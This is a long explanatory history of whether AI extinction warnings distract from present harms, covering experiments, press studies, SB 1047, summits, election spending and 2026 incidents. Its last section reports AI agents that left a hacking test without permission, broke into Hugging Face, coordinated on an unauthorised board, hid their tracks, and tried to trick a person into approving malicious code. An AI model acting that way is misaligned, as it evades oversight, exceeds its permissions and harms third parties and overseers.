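The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms is easier to test than the other objections to them, because it concerns how the warnings affect people and institutions now. Even so, in 2023 most people on both sides simply asserted their answer. That October, Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote "Gender Shades", said that treating hypothetical existential harms as more important diverts resources and lawmakers' attention, which are effects researchers can look for.

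### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction claim as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write proposals for AI that does not exist yet. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

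Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the four effects. Companies still worry about embarrassment from their current products. In February 2024 Google took Gemini's image generator offline because it produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that the effects would amount to distraction, since attention to one danger need not come at the expense of another. They concede some trade-offs. Removing prejudiced text from a model's training data may reduce bias but do little to prevent an AI takeover, so a regulator with few staff might have to choose between the two goals.

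Their version of the argument is harder to defend than it needs to be, because it requires all four effects, while a critic needs only one that is large enough. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. That is a reason to check their evidence, but not to dismiss it.

In their Noema essay, Richards and colleagues explained that distraction might occur because people and institutions can attend to only so much and take cues from one another about what matters. Their own concern was that AI would crowd out climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* remarked that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, but not necessarily a good guide to the greatest risks.

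Talk of extinction could also draw attention to present harms. Economists call two goods substitutes if people who buy more of one buy less of the other, and complements if the two sell together. The forum post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* applies these terms to fears about AI. Someone alarmed by an article on extinction may then read about biased software.

The answer may depend on whose attention is at stake. A reader can worry about both, but newspapers have limited space, parliamentary committees have limited time, and funders have limited money. The distraction claim is therefore four claims, about individual concern, press coverage, lawmakers' time and research money, and evidence about one does not settle the others. For example, voters might stay as worried as ever about discrimination while their ministers spend a year preparing for an AI takeover.

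### What readers worry about

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments on individual concern about AI. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

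Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits using three measures, though not every experiment used all three. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant the chance of it happening within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. If extinction stories distract individual readers, people who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows how the extinction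 headlines changed those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
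| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would be significant by chance. They therefore adjusted the P values to make significance harder to reach. After the adjustment, the only significant change in the table is an increase in concern.

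The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June, so the lack of distraction is unlikely to mean that participants ignored what they read. In June, participants in every group rated AI as much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as much more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

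In the May experiment, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, the result that best fits the distraction claim. The fall narrowly misses statistical significance and is about 5 per cent of the range of the 1-to-10 scale. The larger June experiment found a small rise instead. The plausible range calculated from its P value is roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which makes a fall as large as the one in May unlikely. But June was not an exact repeat, since it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of one of each kind. The paper's text, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction, is therefore more accurate than its title.

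Participants answered after reading five headlines, and years of coverage could have a different effect. They also rated each risk separately, so they could be very worried about everything, while editors and ministers have to choose which risks to focus on. The surveys included some rankings, which do force a choice, but the published test of the distraction claim uses the separate ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. That is fair for individual readers, but the experiments did not test institutions.

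Warnings of extinction may do little to mobilise the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Such warnings are therefore unlikely to displace people's other worries. The result also gives campaigners who fear extinction a practical reason to talk about other subjects.

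### Press coverage: share and amount

Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories about the dangers of AI in one year, 80 of them about present harms, and 200 the next year, 100 of them about present harms. The share of stories about present harms has fallen from 80 to 50 per cent, while their number has risen by a quarter. Critics who say that extinction dominates the conversation rely on the share, people who reply that present harms get more attention than ever rely on the number, and both describe the coverage correctly.

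The share of attention given to present harms matters most where space is fixed. A website can always add a story, but a summit with room for four sessions can't add a fifth, so a smaller share of the programme means less time for present harms. Neither the share nor the total shows what effect the extinction stories had. If the number of stories about present harms rose to 100, but ChatGPT alone would have raised it to 130, the extinction stories displaced 30. If there would otherwise have been only 90, the extinction stories led to 10 more.

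Extinction stories make up a fairly small share of press coverage of AI's negative effects, according to the best available figures. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the famous warnings of 2023. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI, about 51 per cent covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 33 per cent covered legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination, and 7 per cent covered existential risks. One article could count in several categories.

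These figures suggest that extinction did not crowd everything else out of the news. But a front-page warning counts as much as a short item in them, and they combine almost three years into one percentage, which could hide a temporary drop in coverage of other subjects in the spring of 2023. Because of paywalls and missing pages, the researchers had only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, and a language model did most of the sorting. In a comparison with 1,060 items sorted by hand, the model had put about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category. Errors of that size could change the 7 per cent figure somewhat, but they would hardly make extinction the leading subject.

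A study's choice of risk categories can affect how much coverage each risk appears to get. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted 12,385 articles from six countries by type of AI risk. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20 per cent of American articles, but this category combines extinction with ordinary malfunctions. In this category, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails, while right-leaning ones wrote about human extinction. Right-leaning outlets also gave the most coverage to discrimination and toxic content, partly because they complained that AI was biased against conservatives. A study could therefore find plenty of coverage of discrimination even if little of it was about the cases that concern AI ethics researchers.

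Stories about present harms also compete for space with good news about AI. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's work documenting journalists' emphasis on extinction over discrimination and environmental damage. But it cites research finding that critical voices do not dominate news coverage of AI overall, and that industry leads much of it. If so, a story about a biased hiring system may be more likely to be displaced by one about a product launch than by a warning about extinction.

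Researchers have done little large-scale work on how people discuss AI, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). It describes a study by Fast and Horvitz that covered 30 years of the *New York Times* and found growing worry about losing control of AI, as well as hope for its benefits in areas such as health care. That study appeared in 2017, so it could not measure the effect of later warnings about extinction.

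### Grunewald's check of 2023

Swoboda and colleagues take part of their evidence from Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance. In late 2023 he noticed that people were asserting or denying the distraction claim without looking at any data. He collected five kinds of evidence and published them in a forum post.

He first looked at Google searches for 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms or military AI. He compared the months between ChatGPT's release and the spring warnings with the period after the warnings, and measured changes in standard deviations, which reflect how much searches for each term normally vary. Interest rose for 11 of the 14, including "AI ethics" (by 1.0) and "algorithmic bias" (by 0.5). It fell for lethal autonomous weapons (by 0.5) and slightly for the Alan Turing Institute and Emily Bender.

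Grunewald then tried to estimate how interest in extinction affected the other searches, allowing for general interest in AI. Ten of the 14 estimates were indistinguishable from zero. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for Bender rose by about 0.4 and searches for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and for AI ethics by 0.1. Copyright covers far more than AI, so that result is hard to interpret. The small fall for AI ethics fits the distraction claim, though Grunewald's discussion names only copyright as a possible exception. The calculation assumes that nothing unmeasured affected both kinds of search, which he admits is unrealistic.

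He also counted Twitter followers. Well-known critics of present harms gained followers at least as fast after the warnings as before, and the counts for Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, jumped suddenly. The argument over extinction may have made them more famous, but some of their new followers may have come for that argument and learned little about discrimination.

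Grants to ethics organisations continued too, including $1.33 million over three years from the Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League in August 2023. Grunewald's comparison with environmentalism was less conclusive. Exposure to dangerous outdoor air pollution had fallen in richer countries while people there worried about climate change, but he pointed out that it could have fallen even if that worry had been a distraction.

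The evidence from policy was mixed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and between June and November members of Congress introduced bills on issues including workers' rights and deepfakes. At the Bletchley Park summit, however, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. Grunewald accepted this as some evidence of crowding out, but gave it less weight than the executive order because an international summit has good reason to discuss dangers that cross borders.

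The evidence has no control group, since nobody can observe a version of 2023 in which ChatGPT appeared but nobody warned of extinction. Present harms could therefore have gained attention from ChatGPT and lost some of it to the warnings. Grunewald, who says he is closer to the people worried about existential risk, calls each piece of evidence weak on its own. Together, the pieces count against the idea that present harms stopped getting attention in 2023, but they can't show whether those harms would have received even more attention without the warnings.

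He also came to think that the argument over distraction was unimportant. Calling something a distraction implies that it deserves less attention than it gets. Some attention should move towards extinction if it is a serious possibility, but even a little is wasted if the risk is negligible. People who disagree about the size of the risk will therefore disagree about what counts as a distraction, even with the same figures.

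### Lawmakers' time

The case that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is strongest for international meetings. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms they found into 14 categories, including discriminatory outputs, breaches of privacy and copyright, and the exploitation of workers and natural resources. They argue that the agendas of the Bletchley Park summit and the Hiroshima process, the G7's talks on advanced AI, gave priority to speculative catastrophes, leaving a "visibility gap" between what AI was already doing and what governments discussed.

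The review by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues shows that researchers had described a wide range of harms by mid-2023, so governments could not claim to be unaware of them. It is much weaker evidence about the governments themselves, because it covered academic papers and did not count how much of any agenda or law dealt with each kind of risk. Its two main examples are also international discussions of the most advanced models, where concern about catastrophe is likely to be greatest.

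*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises one of the main arguments for existential risk, but agrees that concerns about such risk have played a growing role in policy, citing the British summit and SB 1047. These examples show that extinction gained lawmakers' attention, but not that lawmakers paid less attention to present harms as a result. They could have spent more time on AI overall, or taken some of the time from matters unrelated to AI.

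Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. They produced 15 hours of recorded testimony from 21 witnesses. One hearing was about the future of journalism and another about deepfakes in elections, so the senators spent some time on present harms. The titles of the other hearings, such as "Principles for Regulation", are too broad to show how much time went to present harms.

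Leach also found that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. This fits the critics' complaint that executives dominate policy discussions, but the extinction warnings may not be the reason. Technology companies were evidently invited to testify without a fear of extinction, since she cites earlier research on more than 15 hearings before another Senate committee between 2015 and 2020, in which executives consistently promoted their own idea of privacy as a matter of individual choice.

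A better test would compare laws and hearings from before and after the spring of 2023. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a list of risks that separates dangerous capabilities from problems such as opaque decisions and inadequate regulation. Scoring documents from both periods against such a list would show whether coverage of present harms fell, either in total or as a share of all the risks discussed.

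Some lawmakers have repeated the distraction claim. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

The same article argues that both sides pay too little attention to poorer countries. In Kenya, for example, organised misinformation was already a problem before large language models arrived, and the article argues that such disruption could do much more damage there than in rich countries. A committee in London or Washington could divide its time evenly between extinction and present harms without ever discussing countries like Kenya.

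## 2024 to mid-2026: the dispute enters party politics

In 2023 the public argument was mainly between people who feared extinction and people who considered that fear a distraction. Once legislators began to draft binding rules, the accelerationists, who now included senior politicians, became the main opponents of both groups. By 2026 two rival election funds, each financed largely by people in the AI industry, were spending tens of millions of dollars on American candidates.

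### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used an enormous amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to write and follow a plan to prevent catastrophes, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have sent these plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also have had to be able to switch such a model off. The bill did not address discrimination or privacy.

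Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, as did Musk, who was building AI models himself by then, and more than 100 current and former employees of the leading companies. LeCun and Ng opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who feared that it would hurt universities and developers of open models. The words "directly control" mattered so much to these developers because they can't recall copies of a model once they publish it. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

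These were largely the same opponents as in 2023, but the bill's sponsors were more varied. Three groups put their names to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the organisation behind the extinction statement. Encode Justice is a youth group that began in 2020 with a campaign against using algorithms, of the kind ProPublica had examined, to decide which defendants await trial in jail. Economic Security California Action works on economic inequality.

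Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was making important decisions or handling sensitive data. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he also thought the bill's "stringent" requirements could burden California's leading AI companies.

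That last objection resembles AI ethics researchers' longstanding argument that harm depends on where people use a system and on whom. It is a weak reason to reject this bill, though a good one to pass another law as well, since a rule for the largest models doesn't prevent a rule for hiring software. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the veto message with comments on his blog, thezvi, replied that the bill mostly required a company to have some safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Wiener later introduced SB 53, a narrower bill focused on disclosure, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

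SB 1047 divided Democrats. A Democrat wrote it, a Democratic legislature passed it, and a Democratic governor vetoed it after Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress spoke against it.

### Paris, and an institute without "safety" in its name

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and immediately revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had covered bias as well as the testing of powerful models. On 11 February his vice-president, J. D. Vance, spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported that he warned "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, and described a three-way rift in how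 governments approached AI.

In the favourable opinion piece *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Hodges (2025) noted that Vance did not mean that all safety concerns should "go out the window", a caveat most reports left out. But the speech gave neither research community much comfort. Vance suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, and he treated efforts to correct bias in AI as a threat to free speech. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about 60 other countries supported.

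Three days after the speech, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced in Munich that the UK AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reported the government's statement that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". At its launch in 2023, the institute had promised to study everything from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control over AI.

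The renaming dropped bias from the institute's list of risks but kept loss of control, so people who worry about extinction lost much less than ethics researchers did. Ten days later Kyle told Parliament, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. The AI Now Institute raised a different concern, because the renamed institute would work with the defence ministry's laboratory. It warned that security weaknesses in frontier models make them a threat to national security when armed forces and spies rely on them.

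In March 2025, Wired reported that new instructions to researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute had dropped terms from both sides of the dispute, "AI safety" as well as "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". That June, the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### One report for both kinds of risk

The warning that Kyle quoted to Parliament came from Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the review that Britain had asked him at Bletchley Park to lead. It appeared in January 2025 and was the most ambitious attempt so far to cover both present harms and the risk of extinction in one document. It had 96 contributors, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The British institute provided the secretariat, but the writers had full control over the text and recommended no policies.

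The International AI Safety Report groups risks by how harm comes about, rather than as near-term or long-term. Its three categories are malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic" risks from wide deployment. The chapter on malfunctions therefore discusses bias immediately before loss of control, and the systemic risks include environmental damage, privacy breaches and copyright infringement. This arrangement makes it harder to present either near-term or long-term harms as the only real ones. It also lets the report distinguish risks by the strength of the evidence. The report describes biased output, scams and privacy violations as well established, and evidence of large-scale hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as "gradually emerging".

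The report described a broad consensus that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, but experts disagreed about the next several years. Some found it implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the result would be so severe. The report doesn't give the number of experts who held each opinion. It is honest about the disagreement, but ministers can find experts in it to cite whether or not they want to act.

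Little criticism of the report has been published, so the list of contributors is a better guide to its reception. Deborah Raji, who had measured the improvement in face-analysis software, and Sayash Kapoor helped write the 2025 edition. Arvind Narayanan advised on it alongside Hinton and Russell. Their participation suggests that critics of the extinction framing considered the report worth their time. They did not necessarily agree with every chapter, and the report carries a disclaimer that its text does not represent any particular contributor's views.

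The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition, was published in February 2026 and has a narrower scope. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, the environment and copyright. Bengio said the change followed extensive consultation and that a new UN scientific panel would consider the broader questions. Kapoor and Narayanan stayed on, and the report still discusses jobs, fraud and people's growing reliance on chatbots. Dividing the work between two bodies is sensible if governments read both documents, but it means that one group of experts no longer weighs discrimination and loss of control together, as it did in the first full edition.

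The United States had a representative on the 2025 panel but is not among the countries named in 2026. At the launch of the second edition, Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical" until that year, and that frontier models were now showing early signs of deception and of recognising when they were being tested.

### "Fear-mongering"

In 2025 the main dispute over AI in Washington was whether Congress should stop the states from regulating it. Companies complained that they could not follow 50 sets of rules, and Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on AI. The ban would have blocked Wiener's bill on catastrophes, laws against deepfakes, and a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by automated systems that decide on jobs, housing and loans. People who had spent 2023 arguing about which harms of AI deserved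 priority therefore had the same reason to object. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, although many senators were defending the rights of states or the safety of children and had no position on AI research.

In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted by 404 Media). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

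Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, and its head, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation while stressing how much he had in common with Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Anthropic also assured the administration that its AI was not "woke", a word that Trump's supporters often applied to work on bias. Anthropic, which was founded by safety researchers, thus had a political reason to keep its distance from AI ethics.

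Sacks's accusation resembles the one critics made against Altman in 2023, but those critics wanted stricter rules, written without the companies' help, while Sacks wanted fewer rules. He was right that Anthropic was promoting state regulation, since it had publicly endorsed SB 53. His claim that it was "principally responsible" is much weaker, because states were passing laws on deepfakes and discrimination for reasons unrelated to extinction. Sacks also came from venture capital, so if a commercial interest discredits Anthropic's argument, it discredits his as well.

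### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

A month before that exchange, on 16 September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bluntest popular statement of the argument that AI would cause human extinction. The book soon entered the *New York Times* best-seller lists. Soares was president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

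Its argument begins with how companies make modern AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's answers score well, rather than writing its goals directly, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the model has. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste without supplying energy. They expect a superintelligence to have similarly odd preferences that looked harmless during training. As in Bostrom's argument, it would then take resources that people need. A failed attempt to control it would leave nobody to try again, so the method would have to work the first time. They conclude that governments must stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

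The book's website carried endorsements from Tegmark, former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and Bart Selman, co-chair of the 2009 AAAI panel. Tegmark called it the most important book of the decade.

Reviewers who took the danger seriously were often less impressed. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* points out that the basic story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book dates mostly from 2005 to 2008 and fills about two-thirds of the text. Many people have joined AI safety since then, and plenty reject MIRI's outlook. Much of the disagreement depends on whether progress is gradual. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, researchers can find its odd preferences while it is still too weak to do much damage, and correct their methods. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that lessons from weak systems may fail on one strong enough to escape.

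Transformer's *Book Review* accepted the warning but complained that the book was a chore to read. Kraus (2025) thought the case for AI doom depended on three unsettled questions.

In a review of the book on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described a disagreement within AI safety about how to speak in public. Incrementalists think a moderate tone keeps universities, companies and governments willing to listen. MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language and would respond to a clear statement. Both sides say what they believe, and both also think their message is better publicity. The book's sales show that a blunt book can find readers, but not that it changes the minds of ministers or other researchers.

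### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025, a week after Sacks's post, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026), listed Hinton, Bengio and five Nobel laureates. It also listed Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Glenn Beck, the conservative broadcaster; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Prince Harry and the rapper will.i.am signed too. Gizmodo counted more than 1,300 signatures early on, and the Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000.

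Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, but they did not sign this letter. Their absence spared it the suspicion of commercial motives that both earlier appeals had drawn.

In a comment quoted by The Daily Beast, Stuart Russell said the proposal only demanded adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". That depends on whether anyone could meet its conditions. Researchers who can't agree on whether a loss of control is plausible are unlikely to reach a broad consensus that they have prevented one, so for the foreseeable future the proposal would work as a ban. The second condition, which was new, gave the public a veto. The signatories did not need to share a reason for using it. A religious conservative may object to machines replacing people, and a trade unionist to losing a job, without either believing Yudkowsky's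 story.

Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had ignored the same institute's request for a six-month pause. No major developer stopped work in response to the new petition either.

### Election money

The two sides had meanwhile begun to spend money on elections. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates but may not coordinate with them. Leading the Future, a super PAC founded in August 2025, wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Perplexity, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). It supports Democrats through one affiliate and Republicans through another.

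Public First started a few months later to oppose it and favours stricter rules. Anthropic gave Public First's non-profit arm $20 million in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026), and Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Sledge notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's money on elections. The condition has limited practical effect, because a gift that pays for the group's other work frees money for campaigns. Both networks also include non-profits that do not have to name their donors.

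| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The sums raised are the groups' own claims, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The other figures are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which got its figure for Public First's spending from the group itself. For comparison, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million.

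Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, had written the state's law on frontier AI and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the primary in June 2026. Using federal records, Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on all primaries at $50.7 million, including $21.3 million on Bores. The table gives a slightly higher figure for Bores. The victory also brought setbacks for Leading the Future. Public First's non-profit raised $20 million in about ten days, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

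Leading the Future's better record in November is weak evidence of its influence, since it had backed many candidates in safe seats. By Sledge's count, only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Their largest expenditure in such a race supported Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Candidates also do not always agree with the groups that support them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state regulation.

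Most voters thought by then that AI would do more harm than good, but data centres and jobs had caused much of the anger, so Public First's wins do not show that voters feared extinction. Some politicians combined these complaints with warnings of extinction. In his victory speech, the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff attacked technology billionaires for building bunkers while warning that their own product risked human extinction. This turned the safety researchers' warning into an argument about inequality.

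The new members of Congress whom Public First helped elect included Wiener, who wrote California's bills on catastrophic risk, and Manny Rutinel, one of the legislators behind Colorado's law on discrimination. Donors concerned about AI safety had paid to help elect both. But 41 of the 100 senators can block most bills, so Leading the Future's allies can stop a federal law more easily than Wiener and Rutinel can pass one.

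## July to December 2026: incidents, resignations and calls to slow down

For most of the two years before July 2026, people who predicted an AI catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument, according to a Bloomberg analysis that Insider.gr published in Greek as *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*. AI models sometimes schemed in tests, but most attention went to AI's economic promise and risks. Then AI agents attacked real companies, and within weeks some of the people building AI agents were asking to slow down.

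### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems. The agents had no permission to use the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. They took control of servers and tried to cover their tracks, according to *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer republished by Hindustan Times. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. METR thought the main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

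Other developers soon admitted to similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had hacked into real organisations during tests. According to the Hindustan Times article, Anthropic agents also escaped from a British government test and tried to trick a real person into approving malicious code.

In these incidents, some AI agents pursued a measurable goal far beyond their task, worked together and hid what they had done, which is good evidence that agents can behave this way. The imaginary cleaning robot that covers its own camera to score well also puts a measurable goal ahead of its task, but the agents at OpenAI harmed another company.

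The July incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that some AI agents tend to undermine human oversight, one of the conditions that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* set for a loss of control. It shows less about their ability to do so, because the guardrails had been lowered and the containment was poor, as Klonick described. People also stopped the agents. To kill everyone, AI systems would have to do enormous physical damage and survive an organised attempt to shut them down, and the incidents didn't test whether they could do either.

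The companies reacted before most politicians did. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of the month that it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses were shorter than the six-month pause proposed in 2023, and each company decided for itself what to stop.

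Employees of AI companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on his blog that he feared nobody was ready for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He asked for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's report *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

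### Coxon resigns and Hubinger gives a number

Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", in posts quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many of them sounded calmer in the press than in private.

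Coxon also tried to explain why anyone who believed this would go on building AI. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* includes a Turkish translation of the whole thread. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger. He thought Anthropic's staff understood it but expected nobody else to behave responsibly, and so concluded that they had to build the technology first. He was hopeful that American companies could agree on a slower pace, because the Hugging Face attack had made this more feasible. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which might require a measure as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

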